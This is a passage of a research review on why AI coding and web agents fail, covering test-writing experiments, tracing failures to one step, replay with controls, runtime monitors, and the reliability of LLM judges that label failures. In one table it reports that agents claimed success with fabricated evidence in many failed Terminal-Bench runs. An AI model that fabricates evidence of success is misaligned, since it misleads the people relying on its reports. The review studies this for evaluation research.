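Chen, Peng and colleagues isolated one habit that varies widely between models, writing new test files. In the same minimal framework, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then reran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with instructions changed to encourage the habit in two models and discourage it in two others.

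| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the habit changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

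None of the changes in score was statistically significant, though Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 points. Its average run fell from 46.8 model calls to 30.3, so most of the extra calls had done little to improve its score. Similarly, when Fan and colleagues removed the to-do list, their stronger models' runs became longer but their scores barely changed.

This is consistent with the correlation between validation and success. The models could still run the project's existing tests or check a result with a one-line command, so the experiment measured the value of new test files rather than of checking in general.

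Patel, Tan and colleagues (*PAUSE*, 2026) tested whether stopping to think before editing helps. They took failed OpenHands runs by two models, restored each to the last point where the agent recorded its reasoning before first editing the source code, and let it continue. The table shows how many of these runs then succeeded.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder (223 failures) | Devstral-Small (174 failures) |
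|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| A plan from another copy of its own model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

Thinking again helped very little unless a stronger model did the thinking. Haste was probably not the main problem, at least for Qwen3-Coder, which typically made its first source edit 60% of the way through a run. It had already spent a long time reading and testing, and it still needed someone else to work out the fix. (GPT-5.6 Sol may have known some of the fixes from its training data, since the tasks are public.)

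Which model wrote the plan mattered more than when it was given. On 161 of Qwen3-Coder's failures, a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol rescued 56 runs when given at the usual point, 43 when given after 20% of the actions, and 50 when given after 90%. Neither difference from the usual point was statistically significant.

In live runs, the same plans raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 50.2% to 65.0% in SWE-agent and from 45.4% to 62.2% in OpenHands. The agent's token use changed little, falling by about 5% in SWE-agent and rising by about 5% in OpenHands.

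None of these experiments forced an agent that edits early to read first. A direct test would run an agent that edits immediately, such as SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, several times per task and block its edits for the first ten steps in a random half of the runs. If the blocked runs succeeded more often, early editing would be one cause of the agent's failures. Otherwise, early editing would be better treated as a symptom of a weaker model.

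Such tests should also include tasks the agent can already solve, because interruptions can do harm. Patel and colleagues restarted Qwen3-Coder partway through its runs on 178 tasks it had solved before. It failed 10 with no plan, 10 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with a plan from the weaker Qwen3-30B-Thinking. A monitor that interrupts every long or error-filled run could cause similar failures, since many of those runs would have succeeded if left alone.

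## Whether a failure can be traced to one step

Many studies identify one step where a run went wrong. For example, Gan and colleagues label the first consequential error on web tasks, and Zhao and colleagues label the decisive error on command-line tasks. Such a label explains the failure only if a different action at that step would have changed the outcome.

Some failures can be traced to a single step. In others, any of several changes would have made the run succeed, or the agent could still have succeeded right up to the moment it stopped. A failed run may also succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed, so one successful rerun after changing a step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure.

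### Three time points in 1,184 failed runs

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs came from 21 configurations: seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each in Mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2. The annotators marked up to three steps in each run:

- **Decisive error:** the error that determined the failure, which need not be the first one.
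- **Lock-in:** the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery.
- **First visible sign:** the first output showing that something was wrong, if there was one.

The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and lock-in at about step 12. In runs that had a visible sign, the first one came at a median of about step 16. The median failed run was 27 steps long, so most of the steps in a typical failed run came after the decisive error.

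Agents had a median of only one step in which to recover between decisive error and lock-in, even though these medians are five steps apart. The figures differ because the two medians come from different runs. Suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 14, and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 14 respectively. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 9, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1. In the real data, 39% of runs had no gap, while 239 had a gap of more than ten steps.

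### A wrong folder from step 2 to step 23

In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it searched for the repository and tried to move into its folder. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 continued as if the move had succeeded, but it was still in `/app`, outside any repository.

Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, when the agent began to set up the site in the wrong folder. It wrote every page there without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to add the files to Git and got an error because the folder was not a repository.

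The case shows why the first error message can be a poor guide to the cause, which here came 21 steps earlier. The lock-in label is less convincing, because the agent could probably have moved the finished pages into a repository at any point, even after step 23. The agent had also run two Git commands at step 6, but the published excerpt doesn't show their output. Such commands normally produce an error outside a repository, so the first visible sign of the problem may have come 17 steps earlier than the label indicates.

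### What caused the decisive errors

The annotators assigned each decisive error a single cause. The most common, at 57.9%, was that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

| Group | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on a false premise | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
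| | Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a false-premise error when it had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". It concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in its home directory. But that directory was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator, so the agent almost certainly had full rights already. Its second attempt would run `sudo` only if the folder had been created first, so when the same error appeared again, `/srv/shared` already existed.

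Zhao and colleagues conclude that these agents misuse information more often than they lack ability, but the Gemini run shows that the two can be hard to distinguish. A model that doesn't understand what a missing `sudo` program implies would behave just like one that understands it but fails to check. The annotators agreed closely on causes (a kappa of 0.83), but that doesn't establish which of the two explains such a run.

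The main result holds across configurations. The share of failures caused by misuse of information ranged from 44% (Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands) to 80% (Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2). The 9.4% attributed to the environment is probably too low, because the study excluded runs that crashed.

### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The table sorts all the failed runs by what the agent mainly did after lock-in. "Wasted steps" are all the steps after that point.

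| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents fabricated success in 26% of failures, including runs in which fabrication wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues call it a response to failure, not a cause. But the timing partly follows from how the annotators recognised lock-in. Their criterion was close to the agent no longer trying to fix the problem, and an agent that has started to invent evidence has usually stopped trying.

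Agents also recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. An annotator who labels the first mistake in a failed run as the cause may therefore be choosing an error that agents often recover from.

Zhao and colleagues also found that 92% of agents in successful runs responded to at least one visible error, compared with 37% of agents in failed runs before lock-in. This fits the idea that ignoring warnings leads to failure, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because successful runs have no lock-in. Their agents had the whole run to respond, while agents in failed runs typically had about 12 steps.

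### Whether recovery was really impossible

All three time points depend on hindsight. A failed run contains no successful recovery after any step, so the lack of one can't by itself show when lock-in happened. The annotators had to judge which later actions were still moving towards a fix, and the drafts by Claude Opus 4.6 may have influenced them. Zhao and colleagues say "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

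In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) applied a stricter test on TAU-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer by changing records in a database. The benchmark stores a correct series of actions for each task. After each change the agent made, a program checked whether those actions would still lead to the right final records. If they would not, that change had made the stored solution unworkable.

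Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained a step after which the task could no longer be completed. The share was about 2% on retail tasks and nearly 40% on airline tasks. In the other 530 failed runs, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed.

This is strong evidence that many failures have no point of no return, but the 11.1% figure shouldn't be applied to other agents. Only 64 of the 660 runs in this collection succeeded, and most of the failures came from agents that gave up. A more capable agent might give up less often and make more damaging changes. Still, agents on Terminal-Bench mostly edit files, which they can usually edit again, so points of no return may be rare there too.

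### Finding the responsible step automatically

Reading traces by hand is slow, so several teams have tried using LLMs to find the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test set, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which LLM agents with different roles work together, mostly on questions that require searching the web or reading files.

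Their definition is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Call the new run τ′(t). Then:

Δ(t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(t) = 0

The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened, without rerunning the agents to check. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

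With GPT-4o, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases. It identified the responsible step in 14.2%, barely better than the average of about 11.6% expected from random guessing.

More recent models do better. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs and built a tool that turns the task's rules and tool descriptions into checks, such as whether a count the agent reported matches the data it received. The tool runs these checks on every step and gives any violations to an LLM judge. The table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact annotated step with and without the tool's checks.

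| Type of run | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (TAU-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Most of the variation between rows probably comes from run length. In a three-step run, a random guess is right about a third of the time. The AgentRx column also uses the best of several versions for each type of run, which makes its results look slightly better. On runs of 30 steps or more, the judge still named the wrong step more than half the time.

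High accuracy can also come from patterns in the dataset. Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. Many of those labels mark where the agent gave up, which by convention is at the end of the run. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replaying the run, this rule did little better than chance.

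One way to get more reliable labels is to create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The cause is known, but the insertion can leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of the data, no reasoning text follows the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning text finds the error 99.7% of the time.

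### Several steps can each be enough

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example of why the responsible step may not be unique. An agent skips reading the company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Having it read the policy at step 5, where the failure began, could prevent the failure, but so could correcting the amount at step 40, the action that directly caused the harm.

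Who&When settles such cases by choosing the earliest step. But its definition of a decisive error, read literally, assumes that every action after the correction is also correct. Almost any early mistake would then count as decisive, even one the agent later recovered from, because a perfect continuation would succeed anyway.

Barke and colleagues dispute a label in the Who&When dataset. The label places the failure at a step where one agent had trouble with a web page. The system recovered by switching to an agent that reads files, and failed only after it invented a file path. AgentRx marks the later error because it defines the failure step as the first failure from which the agent didn't recover. A judge that chose the later error would therefore be scored as correct on AgentRx but not on Who&When.

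A run can also contain two mistakes that both have to be corrected. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility between interacting steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be corrected. Let v be the chance of success after a set of corrections. For two steps, A and B, the credit for A is:

½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

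If correcting either step guarantees success, A receives a credit of ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If success requires both corrections, A receives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is also ½. The credit is the same even though a developer could save the run with one change in the first case and would need two in the second. Reporting the success rate after each correction alone and after both is more informative.

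### Replaying a run after a correction

Replay tests what would have happened if a step had been different, so the annotator doesn't have to guess. (Resubmitting the five discarded SWE-bench edits was a simple version, since it changed only which edit the benchmark tested.) *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures, some of them by inserting errors. For each failure without an inserted error, an LLM that knows the correct answer proposes a better action for the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the LLM corrects the second step instead, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error.

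An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points, and its feedback raised the scores of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. The labels are useful, but one successful run after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure.

Tracing a failure to one step is difficult because agents don't behave the same way every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports ten attempts per task by Agent S3, a framework for operating a computer, with GPT-5. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. So about two thirds of the tasks with a failed attempt also had a successful one. Running the agent again would have been enough to solve many of the tasks it failed.

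Unchanged reruns succeed less often on harder failures. When Patel and colleagues restarted failed runs partway without changing anything, only 4–8% succeeded. Even rates this low can distort a step-by-step search, because it stops at the first success. If each replay independently has a 7% chance of succeeding by luck, ten replays will include at least one lucky success about half the time, so the search will tend to place the decisive error too early.

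An agent can also fail the same task in different ways across repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its actions. An agent that fails a task ten times at the same step probably has a specific weakness, but if each failure occurs at a different step, the task may be too hard for the agent, and correcting one step would remove only one of many ways to fail.

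### Separating a repair from a lucky rerun

Canale and Soulis deal with luck by adding a control. They restore a failed run to the moment before step t, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the same agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's original action from the same point five times. The score for a correction is:

repair = share of successes with the correction − share of successes with the original action

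The 62 failures come from a simulated shop's back office, where small models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash issue refunds and handle product recalls. The runs average 66 steps. A failure counted only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely succeeded when restarted from its first irreversible action.

Even among these persistent failures, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. A random step often comes before the agent's mistake, and the agent may not repeat the mistake when it continues from there. Without this control, a method that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

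Thirteen models, most of them current in autumn 2026, read the failed runs and each proposed one correction per run. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore often find a single action that rescues a run, at least in this environment, but five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

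The choice of step mattered a lot in one run, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run failed because an email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

| Step changed | Models that chose it | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34: look up an order | 3 | 1 to 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42: change a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
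| 43: rewrite the email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Steps 34 and 43 could both be valid places to repair this run. The change at step 42 seems to have done harm, since the agent sometimes succeeded from there with its original action. But with only five continuations, a difference of three successes to none could easily be chance (p = 0.17), so the averages over all 62 failures are much more reliable than any one row.

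A model's agreement with the others about the responsible step was also a poor predictor of its success at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models on 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth on repair.

### Restoring the same situation

Replay is a fair test only if the restored environment matches the original. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded action produces exactly the same output as in the original run. Few other studies can do this. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had two LLM coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued running the same agent from there, and the other found three.

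Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show that a run restored from an apparently perfect copy can diverge from the original. In their test environment, tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and compared the run restored from each one with the original run. The saved data were identical, but the restored runs diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. With that position saved too, all 24 matched.

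The divergences never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a model. An LLM agent might react differently to an unexpected tool failure, but the experiment didn't measure that. When a company runs the model on its own servers, exact replay may be impossible, because the model's replies can vary even with the same settings. In that case, researchers need to repeat the continuations and use a control like the one in *ReplayRCA*.

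### Catching a failure before the run ends

If failures are settled early, a monitor might stop or redirect the agent in time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asking whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 partial runs from 300 failures and 300 successes.

The monitor caught 18.2% of failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given a list of the task's main requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. The requirements helped most where the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. They made little difference to environment failures (38% and 42%), which tend to be obvious from the agent's behaviour.

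Some of the misses may be due more to the labels than to the monitor. When GPT-5 was building its website in the wrong folder, an annotator who had seen step 23 could trace the problem back to step 2. A monitor given only the first six steps had much less evidence and could reasonably have judged the run still recoverable.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for web agents built from 2,183 runs by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitor uses simple statistics such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. It can also prompt the agent ten times for its next action and measure how much the answers vary. In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030 but clicked "Previous Month" at steps 8 and 9. The estimated risk crossed the alarm threshold at step 8, and the agent kept clicking around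 the calendar and form until the 30-step limit.

The monitor's success depends on how many good runs its operator is willing to lose. The table gives the best result for each limit on lost good runs, excluding the Claude runs.

| Successful runs stopped by mistake | Failures caught, WebArena-Lite | Failures caught, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| Up to 20% | 44.3% | 44.5% |

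If 30 of 100 runs on WebArena-Lite would succeed, the looser setting could stop six of those 30 while catching about 31 of the 70 failures. That may be worthwhile if runs are expensive and stopped runs can be restarted. An alarm counts as a catch if it comes at any point between the labelled error and the end of the run, so some catches may come too late to save much.

Gemini 3.5 Flash assigned those labels, and on 80% of a 150-run sample its label was within one step of the human annotators' label. Pan and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, say that the agent may still have been able to recover from a labelled error.

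Canale and Soulis report much better results with newer models. In their live test, a supervisor model checks each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs heading for failure and in only 2 of 25 heading for success. Its interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points. They chose these failures because they were repeatable, and the setting was an office with written policies, so the failures were probably easier to recognise than a wrong folder on Terminal-Bench.

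A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair was 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run, but only 30.6 points when it had to act live on the same 62 runs. When acting live, it often stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake when it later had to decide. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them.

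## Whether language models can label failures reliably

Labelling failures by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues needed about 720 hours for 150 tasks. Many benchmark papers therefore use an LLM judge instead. Such judges can match people closely on narrow questions that can be answered from the trace. But some widely used breakdowns of coding failures come from judges with no published accuracy for the categories used.

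### How SWE-bench Pro labels a failed run

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) follow what has become the usual procedure. They read a sample of SWE-agent runs and defined the common failure modes. They then gave GPT-5 these definitions and the last 20 steps of each failed run, and had it write a paragraph of reasoning and choose one label.

The table gives the share of each model's failures, calculated from the published counts.

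| Model | Failures | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Wrong file | Tool use | Context overflow | Stuck in a loop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 37% | 23% | 4% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 541 | 11% | 8% | 2% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 19% | 30% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
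| GPT-4o | 789 | 33% | 26% | 8% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 12% | 23% | 9% | 42% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

A "wrong solution" is a valid patch that doesn't fix the problem. "Tool use" means the agent misused its tools and so couldn't gather information or apply a change. On these figures, Opus 4.1 mostly writes bad fixes, GPT-5 struggles with its tools and Sonnet 4 runs out of context.

Much of the contrast between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 comes from how often each submitted a patch, which can be counted without a judge. In the published counts, tool errors, context overflow and loops occur only in runs that ended without a submitted patch, and the other labels occur only in runs with one. Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failed runs and GPT-5 in 27%. The judge added a reason for each of GPT-5's 394 failed runs without a patch, and in 380 of them the reason was tool use.

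Each run in this analysis could take at most 50 steps and cost at most $2. Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under those limits, but 42.7% in the paper's main results, which have the same step limit and no stated cost limit. Many of its labelled failures would probably have been successes with a higher cost limit. The "Other" category includes runs that hit a cost limit, which may be why that category is so large for Sonnet 4.

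GPT-4o has 789 labelled failures, but the public set has only 731 tasks, so the counts must include repeated runs or tasks from outside that set.

### Where the 87% comes from

Deng and colleagues tried giving an LLM judge the last 10, 20 or 40 steps of a trace and found that its labels matched human labels best with 20. They don't report how closely the labels matched. To support the method, they cite the original SWE-agent study, in which an LLM judge agreed with people 87% of the time.

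In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o sort 248 failed GPT-4 Turbo runs on SWE-bench Lite into nine categories. GPT-4o put 52% of the runs in two categories for fixes that were wrong or too specific, and another 23.4% in a category for failed edits from which the agent never recovered. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than current models.

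GPT-4o's 87% agreement with the researchers' own labels comes from only 15 runs, so it must have matched them on 13. With so few runs, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. GPT-4o also had the reference patch, which makes it much easier to tell that an agent edited the wrong place. The procedure Deng and colleagues describe gives their judge only the end of the trace.

*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later cites the 87% figure as agreement with human experts. Its benchmark has 2,000 tasks in ten programming languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 600 failed SWE-agent runs from each of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, using six categories written for the paper. The 87% was measured with a different judge, different labels and different tasks.

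In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini to assign one label to each failed run. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each of which requires an agent to implement everything in a software release. They call the labels qualitative diagnostics and leave the comparison with human labels to future work.

### The same agent under different categories

Agreement between labelers depends on how hard the categories are to tell apart. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a rounding bug but fixes it only for positive numbers and submits without testing a negative one. Under the SWE-bench Pro definitions, this is fairly clearly a wrong solution, because that category includes incomplete fixes. Under the SWE-Compass definitions, it could be an incomplete solution, inadequate testing or a misinterpreted requirement. Two careful people, or a person and a language model judge, could agree every time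 on the SWE-bench Pro label and disagree on the SWE-Compass one.

The three studies all labelled runs from SWE-agent, and some of the models overlap, but their results differ enough to suggest that labelling reliability is a problem.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% tool use, 1% failure to follow instructions | SWE-EVO: over 60% failure to follow instructions, few tool errors |
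| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% tool use, context overflow or loops | SWE-Compass: at most about 12% for tool errors (including context overflow), loops and rare cases |

Some of the difference must be real. SWE-EVO task descriptions average nearly 2,400 words, so there is a lot to misread, and GPT-5 had up to 100 model calls on that benchmark instead of 50. It also failed only 38 of the 48 tasks, so "over 60%" is about two dozen runs. But the two papers would still lead someone trying to improve GPT-5 to different fixes, one to its tools and the other to how it reads instructions. Running both judges on the same failed runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels. This would take little compute, but none of the three papers reports doing it.

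### How labelling errors change the shares

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly misstate how common a rare failure is. Let p be the true share of failures in a category, s the share of those that the judge detects, and f the share of all other failures to which it wrongly gives the label. Then:

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Take a judge that detects 87% of a category and wrongly applies the label to 5% of other runs. (The 87% here is only an illustration, because the SWE-agent figure is overall agreement and not a detection rate.)

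| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.5% |
| 6% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 54.2% |

If 3% of 1,000 failed runs truly have a given type of failure, the judge finds 26 of the 30 real cases and wrongly labels about 49 other runs. Nearly two thirds of the labels are therefore wrong. If another model's true rate were 6%, the judge would label only about a third more of its failed runs, even though the true rate is twice as high.

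The formula also limits how wrong some published figures can be. GPT-5's figure for failing to follow instructions on SWE-bench Pro is 1%, so the rate of false labels can't be as high as 5%, since false labels alone would then have pushed the figure to about 5%. A low figure can still be an underestimate if the judge missed cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents don't mainly lack coding skill, because the judge attributed only 5–8% of failures to a gap in technical knowledge. If the judge caught half of the real cases and applied no false labels, the true share would be 10–16%.

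If a study measures s and f, it can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, the correction turns a reported 7.5% back into the original 3%. Its accuracy depends on the estimates of s and f, and for a rare category a small error in f changes the corrected rate a great deal.

### What the last 20 steps leave out

A judge that reads only the end of a run may miss the decisive error. The judge used on SWE-bench Pro read only the last 20 steps, so in a run that used all 50 steps, it started reading at step 31. On Terminal-Bench, failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7, just before the last 20 steps of a 27-step run. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and the two medians may come from different runs.

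Agents that have made a decisive error often spend the remaining steps repeating themselves or struggling to use their tools. A judge that sees only those steps could reasonably choose "stuck in a loop" or "tool use" for a run that failed because the agent misread the task at step 4. This might explain part of GPT-5's 70%, but no direct evidence supports it.

However, more text doesn't always help. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels agreed less with human labels when it was given 40 steps than when it was given 20. GPT-5 may have processed the longer excerpt less accurately, or the human labellers may have relied on the end of the run. Newer models handle long traces better, so the comparison would be worth repeating with one of them and the complete run.

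### Runs that don't fit one label

Many judges still have to choose a single label. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests agents that repair code while a user edits it, and its judge must name one main technical failure. The judge is instructed to prefer a specific fault in the code over a "verification breakdown", such as ignoring a failed test. An agent that ignores a failed test and submits a faulty patch is therefore counted only under the fault. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it makes the reported share of verification breakdowns a minimum, and a reader who sees only the chart could conclude that agents check their work well.

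*PrefixGuard* (2026) let its LLM reviewers give a failed run several labels. They had to quote the trace and give the step for each label, and they recorded whether the agent later recovered from the problem. If it had, the problem didn't count as the cause of the failure.

Of 500 failed runs, 224 received at least one of the five labels and 129 showed only other problems. The reviewers could not assess the remaining 147, which included 13 of the 125 runs on WebArena and 87 of the 125 on SkillsBench. A judge that had to choose a label for every run would have produced charts that looked complete for both benchmarks, but most of the SkillsBench labels would have been guesses.

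Some questions about failures can be answered with fixed rules instead of a language model judge, as *SWE-smith* (2025) does. Its program first checks whether the run crashed, overflowed its context or hit a limit. If the agent submitted a patch, the program records a wrong location when the patch misses any source file changed in the reference patch, and a wrong edit otherwise. These rules have the usual weakness of comparisons with a reference patch, but they always give the same run the same label, and readers can see exactly what each label means.

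### Where judges do match people

The best-known validation of an LLM judge for agent failures uses MAST, a list of 14 failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which introduced MAST, reports a kappa of 0.88 between human annotators. With worked examples in its prompt, OpenAI's o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels, which is good agreement for a model now two years old.

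Its plain accuracy was 94%, but that figure is flattering, because most of the modes are absent from most runs.

Finding each error is much harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe TRAIL as a set of 148 long traces from SWE-bench Lite and the question-answering benchmark GAIA, with errors labelled by people. In the original TRAIL study by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the location of an error right only 11% of the time.

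Results from 2026 are better, especially for narrow questions. Fan and colleagues' judge, which only had to name which of four stages went wrong first, agreed closely with people (a kappa of at least 0.81). Naming the exact step where a long run went wrong is still difficult, even for GPT-5 with AgentRx's checks.

Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 to 0.77, and it makes little sense to expect much higher agreement from a judge on the same categories. o1's result on MAST is in that range, so a good judge with clear definitions and examples may already be about as consistent as a second human annotator on some taxonomies. LLM judges of task success did worse in *AgentRewardBench*, but that study tested older models on a different question.

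### Following a label back to the trace

Another response is to make each label easy to check. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released Transect, a program that turns a long run into a timeline. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) separates facts read directly from the log, such as token use, from labels that an LLM assigns using categories the researchers have defined. A reader can click on any label to see the steps behind it, and the stored results include the LLM's prompt, input and answer.

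In the example run, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning paper, using 79 helper agents and about 13 million tokens. Opus 4.7 was also the judge, and labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity. It gave the same label all five times for 474 outputs (81.7%). The report marks the outputs whose labels varied.

Pilditch and colleagues say that this measures stability, not accuracy. A judge that misunderstands a category can make the same mistake five times. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled as forming a hypothesis, which could mean that the agent had few ideas, or that hypotheses tend to appear inside outputs with a different main purpose. The judge would have missed those hypotheses every time, because it could give each output only one main label. Someone has to read the outputs to find out which explanation is right, and Transect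 makes it much easier to know where to look.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that a coding agent asked to analyse a collection of traces may parse the data wrongly or pick convenient examples, and that these mistakes are hard to spot in its final summary. In Transluce's tool Docent, the agent must now write its method as a plan. Query steps select the runs, and reading steps send them to an LLM with a fixed prompt and answer format. By default, a person reviews the plan before the LLM reads anything, and the claims in the LLM's answers link to passages in the trace.

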